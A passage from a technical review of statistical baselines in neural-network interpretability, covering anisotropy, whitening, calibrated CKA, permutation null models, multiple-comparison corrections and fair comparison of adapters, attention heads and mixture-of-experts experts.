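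Recent models are at least as uneven. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) covers 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the layers it focuses on, the average cosine between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but capturing 98% of the variance takes 3,477 principal components in OPT and only two in Qwen3. A shared mean and uneven variance can therefore occur separately, and the average cosine alone doesn't reveal the difference between these two models.

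Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, computed the effective dimension directly, after subtracting the mean:

| Model and layer | d | Effective dimension | 1/√d | Typical cosine by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, last | 512 | 113 | 0.044 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 small, last | 768 | 1.4 | 0.036 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, last | 3,584 | 19 | 0.017 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middle | 3,584 | 1.02 | 0.017 | 0.99 |

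The worked example is less anisotropic than some of the entries in the table. Pythia-70M has the smallest d in the table but the largest effective dimension, so a wider stream doesn't guarantee a lower chance level.

The last row can be misleading because of massive activations, a few enormous values that appear on particular tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, which limits the effective dimension to about 2. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the share falls from 97% to 3% when the first token of each text is left out. If texts are 1,000 tokens long, 99.8% of random pairs don't include a first token, so the effective dimension computed from all tokens is almost uninformative about a typical pair. Leaving out the first token doesn't solve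 the problem in every model, since the component still holds 99.7% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B.

Scaling every activation to length 1 limits the influence of such tokens. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) did this for six models and found that 30 principal components still held 40–90% of the variance, in streams of roughly 5,000 dimensions. Even 40% implies an effective dimension below 190. The paper pooled activations from all layers, so differences between layers may explain part of the concentration.

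The vectors that modules write can be less uneven than the stream they add to. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the stream, and found an average cosine of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers. They counted any cosine below −0.1 as the next layer correcting the one before. If all orientations are equally likely, −0.1 is more than 6 standard deviations from zero at d = 4,096. When they drew each layer's output independently from its real distribution, −0.1 was about 3 standard deviations from zero. The standard deviation was roughly twice as large, which corresponds to an effective dimension of around 900.

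Patrawala and colleagues' conclusion still holds after the change, since the corrections appear on nearly all tokens. A single cosine of −0.1 found by searching through many pairs of layers would be much less convincing. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about one pair in 700 deviates by at least 3 standard deviations in a given direction, and about one in a billion by at least 6.

### Correcting for a shared mean

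The simplest correction, which Ethayarajh used, subtracts the average cosine of random pairs from each score, separately for every layer. Let c be the share of the squared length that the mean supplies, and let ρ be the cosine between two activations after removing the mean. For activations of equal length, the ordinary cosine is approximately

c + (1 − c)ρ

Subtracting c from the cosine leaves (1 − c)ρ instead of ρ. With c = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, the cosine is 0.995 and the corrected score is 0.005. The correction puts unrelated pairs at zero but leaves layers with different values of c on different scales.

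If random words have a cosine near 1, the corrected similarity can't be far above 0, even for identical vectors. In GPT-2's last layer, Ethayarajh found a corrected similarity close to 0 between uses of the same word in different contexts, and he took this to mean that the representations there depend almost entirely on context. That may be true, but this measure can't establish it.

Dividing by 1 − c restores the scale but also magnifies measurement error, by a factor of 100 when c is 0.99. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) lists 1 − c for each model and found baselines above 0.90 in several Qwen models.

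When anisotropy is extreme enough, too little signal remains to recover. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared which emotions twelve models represent as similar. One highly anisotropic model, the base version of Gemma-3 1B, had rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the others. The paper treats this as a measurement failure caused by noise, not as a finding about how the model represents emotions. A dominant coordinate that determines the similarity ranking could produce the same pattern, and standardizing the coordinates would help distinguish the two explanations.

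Subtracting a constant never changes the order of scores within a layer, so it is unnecessary when only the ranking matters. High cosines between random pairs don't by themselves make that ranking useless. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) searched recordings for spoken words by ranking raw cosines. The speech model they used has one coordinate whose average is far larger than the others in nearly every layer, yet 55% of the top ten results contained the right word, compared with 17% for standard acoustic features.

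Centring subtracts the mean activation before any cosine is computed. This recovers ρ directly if the mean comes from the right population of prompts, but it also removes whatever those prompts have in common. If every prompt is a harmful request, for example, centring removes part of the representation of harm. Centring a small group also creates negative cosines between its members, as with the three vectors 120° apart described earlier.

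In Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments, centring brought cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In those layers, the dominant coordinates varied so much that they still largely determined the cosines after centring. This failure wouldn't show up in the average cosine, because centring pushes the average towards zero whether or not the variance is spread evenly across coordinates.

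A difference of means removes the shared mean, since both averages contain m, but it doesn't correct for the covariance. If each average comes from n independent activations, the random error in their difference has covariance 2S/n, which has the same effective dimension as S. Using more prompts makes the error smaller but doesn't spread it over more directions. If the error dominates, two unrelated difference-of-means directions in the worked example have a typical cosine of 0.16.

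A cosine of 0.04 between two misalignment directions would therefore be unremarkable there, although it would be almost 3 standard deviations from zero in an isotropic stream of the same width. If the answers come in pairs, as Haseeb and Tahir's did, the relevant covariance is that of the paired differences, which researchers can compute from the same data.

### Correcting for uneven variance

Standardizing subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, and improved agreement with human judgments in every layer except the early ones of BERT. They also tried replacing each value in a vector with its rank within that vector, which helped in all layers but often less. Ranking needs no data beyond the two vectors, but it discards the sizes of the differences between values, and the dominant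 coordinates still tend to take the top or bottom ranks.

Standardizing works well when the dominant axes coincide with single coordinates, as they did in these models. It can't remove an axis that runs diagonally through many coordinates. For example, if all 5,120 coordinates have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, standardizing changes nothing, and the effective dimension is only 98. If a dominant coordinate carries the behaviour of interest, standardizing shrinks that signal too.

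A more drastic option is to remove the top principal components, whatever their direction. This assumes that they contain nothing relevant, which is sometimes true. At the layers where two components hold 98% of the variance, Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a text was in. The classifiers did no better than chance using only those two components, but were right 96–99% of the time using the rest. A metric that first reduces the activations to their top components had made the languages appear to share representations, because it discarded the directions that distinguish them.

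Intervention experiments also support this. Quemy added perturbations of equal length to GPT-2's last layer and measured the change in output probabilities as a KL divergence. The change was 0.12 nats for perturbations along the eight directions of highest variance, 0.56 for random directions, and 6.0 for directions chosen for their influence on the output. An overlap that comes mostly from the highest-variance directions may therefore involve a part of the space that hardly affects this model's output.

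Removing the first principal component can also make sparse autoencoders more consistent across training runs. These autoencoders describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Delisle and Tan trained them from different random starting points and looked for the 50 most important directions of one run in another. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of those directions reappeared. When they removed the first principal component before the autoencoder and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% reappeared. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first principal component.

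For the class averages in BERT-base, however, removing the top eight components would delete up to 84% of the signal that Subedi and colleagues wanted to keep. The number of components removed also matters. The usual rule is to remove one for every hundred dimensions, which means seven for a 768-dimensional stream. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing one worked better in RoBERTa, and that no number brought a significant improvement in the last layer of GPT-2. A researcher who tries several numbers and reports the one with the highest overlap introduces a selection effect.

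Whitening multiplies the centred activations by S^(−1/2), which keeps every direction but rescales them all to have equal variance. For directions that vary like the activations, the expected squared cosine is then 1/d again. In the worked example, whitening shrinks the dominant axis by a factor of 36 relative to the others.

Whitening also magnifies the directions with the least variance, where estimation error is largest, so it is unreliable with too few samples. If we whiten n activations with a covariance estimated from those same n, and n is no larger than d, every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/(n − 1), provided that the activations are linearly independent. With 50 prompts, the cosine is about −0.02 for every pair, whether the prompts are near-duplicates or unrelated. Researchers avoid this by using far more samples than dimensions, or by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue.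 The size of the constant then determines how strongly whitening corrects for anisotropy.

Whitening also reduces the influence of a behaviour that has high variance because the model represents it strongly, and it can increase the influence of a less prominent concept. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that separates true from false statements held about 1% of the variance at layer 25, while one other direction held 33–36%. Whitening would give the two directions equal variance.

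A comparison with a module requires transforming the module's vectors too. The columns of a write matrix are in the same space as the activations, so they must also be multiplied by S^(−1/2). Vectors that read from the stream must be multiplied by S^(1/2) to preserve their dot products with activations, so that they still describe the same model. Neither set of singular vectors stays orthogonal, so the subspaces need new orthonormal bases before projections are computed.

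### The causal inner product

Whitening makes the activations the standard for what counts as even. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed another standard in 2024, based on how a model chooses words. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final state of the stream. The causal inner product of two such vectors γ and γ′ is

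γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this is the ordinary dot product after whitening by Σ. The purpose is to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. The covariance counts every token once, so a fragment that almost never occurs has as much influence as a common word.

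Activations need the opposite transformation, because multiplying the unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2) leaves the token scores unchanged only if we multiply the activations by Σ^(1/2). *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) applies Σ^(1/2) to differences between activations and compares this with leaving them unchanged. Applying Σ^(−1/2) to a direction in the residual stream would enlarge the axes that Σ^(1/2) shrinks.

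In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the particular axes of Σ matter. They transferred concept directions between languages in 17 models, whitening once with the real Σ and once with a fake one that had the same eigenvalues but random axes. The real Σ beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of cases and the fake one in 51.0%. They conclude that any benefit comes from damping large variances in general. But both versions won only about half the time, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. The test shows that whitening didn't help with this task, and it provides little evidence about tasks where whitening does help.

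Acharya and colleagues' main finding is that difference-of-means directions for concepts such as verb tense have more of their energy in the low-variance directions of Σ than an even spread over the variance would give. This was true in all 17 models, with an average score of −0.28, where 0 means an even spread. But random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28, because they give each axis the same energy while the variance is concentrated in a few. When they compared concepts with random directions, the gap averaged −0.08 and had the expected sign in 13 of the 17 models. More than two thirds of the original effect is therefore what random directions would produce in a space this uneven.

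Orthogonality in a whitened space needs a comparison of the same kind, because unrelated directions in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Kiho Park and colleagues also predicted that, in a hierarchy, the difference between the vector for a narrow category, such as dogs, and the vector for a broader one, such as animals, should be orthogonal to the broader category's vector. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) examined this prediction in the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. According to the paper, the pattern can arise from the spectrum that word co-occurrence statistics produce, without a mechanism in the model devoted to hierarchies.

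## Which null model should a score be compared with?

The corrections for rank and for anisotropy give different chance levels because they assume different things about what an unrelated module looks like. Neither assumption suits every claim. A null model keeps some properties of the real comparison and randomizes the rest. If a score is well above the null model's, the properties it keeps can't explain the score, but any property it randomizes still could.

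| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| uniformly random directions or subspaces | dimension and rank | Would any subspace of this size score as high? |
| random rotation of the module | dimension, rank and singular values | Would this module score as high if it pointed elsewhere? |
| random vectors with the activations' covariance | the uneven spread of activations | Would any activation-like vector score as high? |
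| shuffled labels or pairings | the activations themselves | Would the score be as high if the labels or pairs meant nothing? |
| adapters trained on unrelated tasks | base model and training method | Would fine-tuning on something else give the same overlap? |
| other training seeds | task, data and training method | Would another run give a different answer? |

### What the null models leave open

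Wang used random rotations to test connections between attention heads in GPT-2. Rotating a head's matrix keeps its singular values, so each pair of heads gets a baseline with the right mean and spread. For heads 4.7 and 8.10, the real score was 15.7 standard deviations above the average of 4,000 rotations. But many pairs in a trained network may score well above their random rotations. Wang therefore selects connections using Bradley Efron's empirical null, whose centre and spread come from the observed scores. This works if most pairs have no special connection.

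*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) looks for heads whose weights map words to related words, and repeats the search on random matrices that match the real ones in shape, mean and standard deviation, but not in rank. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed, compared with five of the random matrices. Each head's matrix in this model has rank 64, while a random matrix of the same 1,600 × 1,600 shape has an effective rank of about 800, so rank could explain part of the gap. A baseline of rotated heads would rule out this explanation, because rotation preserves rank.

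A null model can also differ unintentionally from the real comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) examines how much the model's output changes when researchers shift an activation in various directions. Earlier work had replaced uniformly random directions with ones that matched the covariance of real activations. But it computed each direction by subtracting the original activation from a random one, so each direction contained the negative of the original activation, which the directions under test did not. The paper proposes mixtures of activations without this component.

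Using other vectors from the same model as the baseline avoids estimating a covariance. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) measures the cosine between a head's output at a token and that token's own value vector, then subtracts the cosine between the same output and the value vector of a randomly chosen earlier token. This removes any similarity the output has to value vectors in general, although the paper notes that it doesn't control for every source of anisotropy.

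Some null models are too easy to beat. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), which studies attention in models of protein sequences, first considered a network with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences. Neither produced any attention weights above the threshold for inclusion, so there was nothing to compare. The paper instead shuffled the real attention weights from each token, which kept their sizes but changed which tokens they applied to.

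Adapters for unrelated tasks are usually a stricter baseline than random matrices because fine-tuned models have much in common. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) decomposed 500 adapters for Mistral 7B, each trained on a different task, and found most of their information in 16 or fewer shared directions per layer. A shared random seed could explain part of this. Ponkshe and colleagues also found more overlap between harmful and useful updates than random subspaces would have.

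The cosine between two adapters trained for the same task on the same base model, but with different seeds, is a useful upper reference point. It was 0.424 in the image models that Watanabe and colleagues studied. In those models, a cosine of 0.3 between adapters for different tasks would be about 71% of the same-task value.

### A score far above random that means little

*Mostly Reading* (2026) compares 150 rank-8 adapters, each trained on a different document. The average cosine across their 11,175 pairs is 0.0066. Cosines between random rank-8 updates of the same shapes average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.00002. The average adapter pair is therefore about 330 standard deviations above chance, and the lowest-scoring pair is 192 above.

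If someone had trained only two of these adapters, on two reports about the same company, and found a cosine of 0.0066, it would look like overwhelming evidence of shared facts when compared with random updates, even though it equals the average for pairs of these adapters. The standard deviation across real pairs is 0.0012, 60 times that for random updates, and a pair would need a cosine of about 0.0086 to exceed 95% of the others.

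The documents' content does have a small effect. Subspace overlap correlates with the documents' similarity in meaning at 0.122, which accounts for about 1.5% of the variance. If two documents' similarity is two standard deviations above average, their expected overlap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average.

The paper tested this correlation by shuffling the document labels across adapters 10,000 times. The observed value was 4.4 standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled values. Treating the 11,175 pairs as independent would have given about 13 standard deviations, but each adapter appears in 149 pairs, so one unusual adapter affects all 149. Shuffling the labels by adapter keeps that dependence in the null model.

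### How width inflates similarity between models

The most fully developed correction comes from research that compares whole models. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when one network handles images and another text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a network's width and depth can produce much of the evidence for this.

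To compare two models, researchers give both the same n inputs, such as images and their captions, and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives a table X with n rows and d_x columns and a table Y with n rows and d_y columns. The most common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting each column's mean, let C = XᵀY/(n − 1), whose entries are the covariances between the coordinates of X and those of Y. Let C_X and C_Y be the covariance matrices of X and Y. Then

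CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖C_X‖ ‖C_Y‖)

which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that X and Y are unrelated and that all their coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. One entry of C is

Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ) / (n − 1)

where x and y are one column of each table and ȳ is the mean of y. If we hold y fixed, the sum has mean 0 and variance Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², which averages n − 1. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives the entry an average square of 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y entries, so

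expected ‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

Each covariance is close to zero, but there are so many that their squares add up. When the widths are small compared with n, ‖C_X‖ is about √d_x and ‖C_Y‖ about √d_y, so the chance level of CKA between two models of width d is roughly d/n.

For wider models the denominator grows as well. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation that covers this case:

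chance CKA ≈ √(d_x / (d_x + n + 1)) × √(d_y / (d_y + n + 1))

For two models of equal width and 1,024 inputs, the number that Gröger and colleagues used, it gives:

| Width of both models | Chance CKA |
|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 |
| 768 | 0.43 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 |

As d grows with n fixed, the CKA expected by chance approaches 1. Unrelated points in a very high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two sets of them have nearly the same geometry. Gröger and colleagues prove that this inflation also occurs when the representations share a real signal.

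Chance CKA is lower for real activations because they are anisotropic, meaning that their variance is uneven across directions. Accounting for this in the calculation approximately replaces each d with the effective dimension. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where Quemy found an effective dimension of 19, chance CKA with 1,024 inputs would be about 0.02 instead of 0.78. For cosines between single activations, anisotropy raises the chance level instead.

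Debiased versions of CKA already existed. CKA can also be computed from two n × n tables, one for each model, that hold the dot products between the inputs' activations. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the activations, which are positive whether or not the models are related. The debiased version sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts for the centring. For unrelated data it averages about zero and can be slightly negative.

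Murphy and colleagues compared image models with recordings of human brain activity that contained far more measurements than images. Ordinary CKA stayed high for random data, and shuffling the images in the brain recordings changed it little. Debiased CKA was zero in both cases. When images and recordings were correctly paired, debiased CKA was slightly positive for fMRI but not for MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to a representation raised its ordinary CKA with another. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) extends the debiasing correction to cases where researchers record only some of a network's neurons.

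Width matters much less for scores based on nearest neighbours. For each input, mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) finds the k most similar inputs in each model and reports the share that the two lists have in common. If the models are unrelated and there are n inputs, each neighbour in one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is about 0.01 at any width.

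### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Depth inflates scores because researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Gröger and colleagues show that for M layer pairs whose chance scores have a standard deviation of about σ, the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M). If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the maximum is about 1 standard deviation above the average for two models with two layers each, and about 4 for two models with 128 layers each. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real increase is smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

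Their correction starts by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each image is paired with a random caption. This breaks any relationship between the models while leaving each one's width, covariance and outliers intact. They compute the score for K shuffles, put these K scores in order together with the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With K = 200 it is the 191st of 201 values. The calibrated score is

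(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1. Suppose that τ is 0.80 for a pair of wide models and 0.16 for a narrow pair. Raw scores of 0.85 and 0.37 then both become 0.25.

The same shuffles give a p-value. If b of the K shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, then p = (b + 1)/(K + 1). The rows are exchangeable if every pairing would be equally likely for unrelated models. In that case, an unrelated pair exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, whatever the score or the distribution of activations.

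Calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't correct the maximum score for the number of layers. Two unrelated models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 layer pairs. About 38 of these would exceed their own 5% thresholds by chance, and the maximum would come from one of them. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once, compute the full grid of scores and record its maximum. They then compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. The method goes back to Westfall and Young (1993). In simulations with unrelated models, raw maxima rose with the number of layers but calibrated maxima did not.

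Shuffled pairings and random subspaces can give different baselines for the same score. Park and colleagues also used CKA to compare their subspaces for the correct answer and for the model's choice. The score was 0.4 to 0.8, compared with up to 0.2 for random subspaces. Their random baseline projects the same activations onto both subspaces, so some similarity remains. Shuffling the activations on one side would remove this remaining similarity and test whether the two projections are related at all. The random subspaces test whether the projections are more closely related than arbitrary projections of the same data.

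### What remains of the convergence between models

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

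They conclude that the apparent convergence in global geometry largely disappears, but that models come to agree on which inputs are close to one another. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The debiased CKA result supports the claim about global geometry better than the linear CKA result, since linear CKA's 0.45 is still a moderate trend. Debiased CKA also had a clear trend before calibration, so correcting the average for width wasn't enough.

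After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models were significantly similar on both kinds of measure. For CKA, however, the increase in similarity with capability mostly disappeared.

The agreement covers which inputs are neighbours, but not how close they are. A version of CKA that depends only on very short distances had raw scores near 1, but calibrated scores of about zero. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinction between which inputs are neighbours and how close they are matters more than the one between local and global structure. The paper points out that mKNN compares the identity of neighbours while CKA compares numerical similarities, so the two measures differ in more than scale.

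To separate these differences, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. They link all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length, and count the links that two models' trees share. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated trees share about two of their 1,023 links at any width. After the same calibration, agreement on these links generally rose with model capability, as mKNN did. The trend weakened on both measures when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links or neighbour distances to match. Models therefore seem to converge in some of their global structure too, and the earlier result depended partly on which global measures Gröger and colleagues tested.

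### Searching through modules

Looking for the module that best matches a behaviour's direction creates the same selection effect as looking for the best pair of layers. In a model with 48 layers and a 5,120-dimensional stream, putting a rank-1 adapter on the two matrices in each layer that write to the stream gives 96 output directions. If none of them is related to the behaviour, each one's cosine with the behaviour's direction has a standard deviation of 0.014, and the largest of the 96 cosines, ignoring sign, is about 0.038 on average.

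A researcher who tested only one adapter could treat a cosine beyond ±0.027 as significant at the 5% level. Among 96 unrelated adapters, about five exceed that value by chance, and the probability that at least one does is over 99%. The 5% threshold for the largest of the 96 cosines is 0.048. Testing a separate behaviour direction from each of the 48 layers makes 4,608 comparisons, and the largest cosine expected by chance rises to about 0.054, or less if directions from neighbouring layers are similar. These figures assume an isotropic stream.

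In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated this problem by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, and found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialized BERT model and 300 film reviews. It correlates every principal component at every layer with whether the review is positive. Several correlations have p-values below 0.05, even though the network is untrained.

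Correcting for multiple comparisons removes those results, but it doesn't remove every false finding from a random network. A classifier trained on the same activations predicts sentiment better than chance, because even random weights preserve some information about the words in the input. Since the classifier's accuracy really is above chance, the trained network's score should be compared with the random network's. The paper recommends several such baselines, including networks with only one block randomized and partly trained checkpoints.

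The simplest correction for a search is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *BERTology Meets Biology* used it in 2020 when reporting the highest score over all attention heads. For 96 modules, each p-value must be at most 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. The smallest p-value that n random draws can give is 1/(n + 1), so this threshold requires at least 1,919 draws. Comparing the real maximum with the maximum from each draw is a single test, so 20 draws can give a p-value below 0.05. Unlike Bonferroni's correction, this comparison also accounts for similarity between modules.

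### Why permutation doesn't carry over directly to weights

The shuffling method needs paired samples. Two models' activations are paired because both models received the same inputs, but the weights of two modules are not paired this way. The coordinates of the residual stream are a poor substitute because shuffling them treats all coordinates as interchangeable, when a few often dominate. Two modules that write to the same dominant coordinate would then look related even if they had nothing else in common.

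Even with activations, the rows must be exchangeable. For example, tokens from the same text resemble each other, so researchers should shuffle whole texts instead of single tokens. Gröger and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted shuffle for grouped data.

One kind of permutation that does work on weights is reordering the neurons of an MLP, which doesn't affect its output. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use it in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Random initialization gives the neurons no preferred order, and standard training methods treat them all alike. If two models started from independent random weights, shuffling the neurons of one should therefore make no systematic difference to their similarity. They tested 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 pairs with a common origin, even when one model had trained on another 750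 billion tokens.

This method tests whether two models share ancestry. Models from different seeds count as independent even if they trained on the same data, while two models fine-tuned from the same base always count as related. The method also can't calibrate a module's overlap with a direction in the residual stream, because reordering an MLP's neurons leaves the span and singular values of its down-projection unchanged. Every shuffled copy therefore has the same overlap as the original.

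When the direction comes from labelled prompts, researchers can shuffle the labels instead. With 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, like those of Haseeb and Tahir, they could repeatedly swap the labels in a random subset of pairs, compute a new difference of means and measure its overlap with every module. The swapped directions reflect the anisotropy of the real differences, so researchers don't need to estimate a covariance. Taking the highest overlap in each round also corrects for searching across many modules. The test is somewhat conservative because the swaps rarely cancel the original direction completely.

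For comparisons between adapters, unrelated adapters can serve as the null samples, as in *Mostly Reading*. They must match the adapter of interest in rank, amount of data and training settings. This takes a lot of compute because each sample requires a training run. With 20 unrelated adapters, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough for one test at the 5% level.

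## How can an adapter, an attention head and an expert be compared fairly?

Experts are the hardest of these modules to calibrate. Their width differs between models, one model can contain thousands of them, and each processes only the tokens routed to it. Any of these factors can raise an expert's score even when the expert is unrelated to the behaviour.

### Width and number

An expert's chance level is its number of neurons divided by d, up to a maximum of 1. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) and *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) list the sizes of many open models, including these:

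| Model | Stream, d | Neurons per expert | Chance level | Experts in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 3B-A800M | 1,536 | 512 | 0.33 | 1,280 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 768 | 0.375 | 6,144 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2,048 | 1,024 | 0.5 | 1,024 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 2,880 | 1 | 768 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 1 | 256 |

An OLMoE expert can score at most twice its chance level. Experts in gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral score 1 for every direction, as ordinary MLPs do.

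The number of experts will probably keep growing. Li and Rothermel (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, analysed more than 2,000 pretraining runs and found that performance kept improving as the total number of parameters rose, while the best expert size depended on how many parameters were active per token and hardly at all on the total. Developers who follow these results will add experts instead of widening them. This doesn't change each expert's chance level, but it gives researchers more experts to search.

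Searching for the best match raises the score expected by chance less for wide modules than for narrow ones. An unrelated expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B captures 0.375 of a direction on average, and the best of all 6,144 would capture about 0.43. If we treat each of the 4.7 million expert neurons as a separate module, the best cosine expected by chance is about 0.12, more than five times the typical cosine of 0.022.

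Searching for the best expert can also distort comparisons between whole models, because a model with more candidates has more chances to score well. Herbst and colleagues tested whether expert neurons respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary MLPs. For each of 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "inside a fraction", they trained small classifiers on the activations of every expert or MLP in a model and reported the best result. Experts did better, especially when the classifier could use only one neuron. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from, while the ordinary model Qwen3-4B has 36 MLPs.

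Each expert's classifier also had less data, because it used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. With a quarter of 5,000 tokens held out for testing, an MLP gets 1,250 test tokens and an average Qwen3 expert gets about 78. If the classifiers had learned nothing and were each right half the time on average, the best of 36 MLPs would score about 53% and the best of 6,144 experts about 71%. This effect can't explain the many near-perfect scores reported for experts, but it could widen the gap between experts and MLPs for harder concepts.

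Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, found the same advantage for experts on a different set of concepts. They acknowledge that choosing the best of many components favours mixture-of-experts models, and they present selecting on the test data and reporting test scores as a mitigation. This leaves the bias in place, because selection favours components that scored well by chance, and the reported scores still include that chance advantage. Choosing the component on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the bias.

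### Different tokens for different experts

A router multiplies a token's stream vector by a matrix to get one score per expert. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The tokens that reach an expert come from particular regions of the activation space and have their own mean and covariance. A chance level that allows for anisotropy has to be computed from those tokens, since the covariance of the whole layer may be very different.

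Routing can also make an expert look relevant to a behaviour. Suppose a model's misaligned answers happen to contain more code than its aligned ones. The misalignment direction, computed as a difference of means, then has a component for code, and an expert that mostly receives code may write along that component. The expert would score well against the direction without contributing to misalignment.

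A fair comparison also depends on the choice of text. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the deeper layers, the model used nearly the same experts to read both, but its choices diverged once it began answering the question. Routing statistics from prompts are therefore a poor guide to which experts the model uses when it answers.

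Some experts receive far fewer tokens than others. *MoE Lens* (2026) examines DeepSeekMoE, where uniform routing would give each expert about 9.4% of tokens, and finds that a small set of experts handles most of the tokens. Averages over few tokens are noisy, and this noise can look like specialization. When Herbst and colleagues measured how far each expert's mix of tokens departs from the layer's overall mix, they corrected for this noise by comparing each expert with a simulated one that drew the same number of tokens at random.

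Uneven routing also raises the overlap between sets of neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each expert neuron by the size of its contributions to the stream, including the router's weight. They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each of nine kinds of text, such as medical questions or code. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sets from two samples of the same kind of text shared 66% of their neurons, whereas random sets would share 6.25%.

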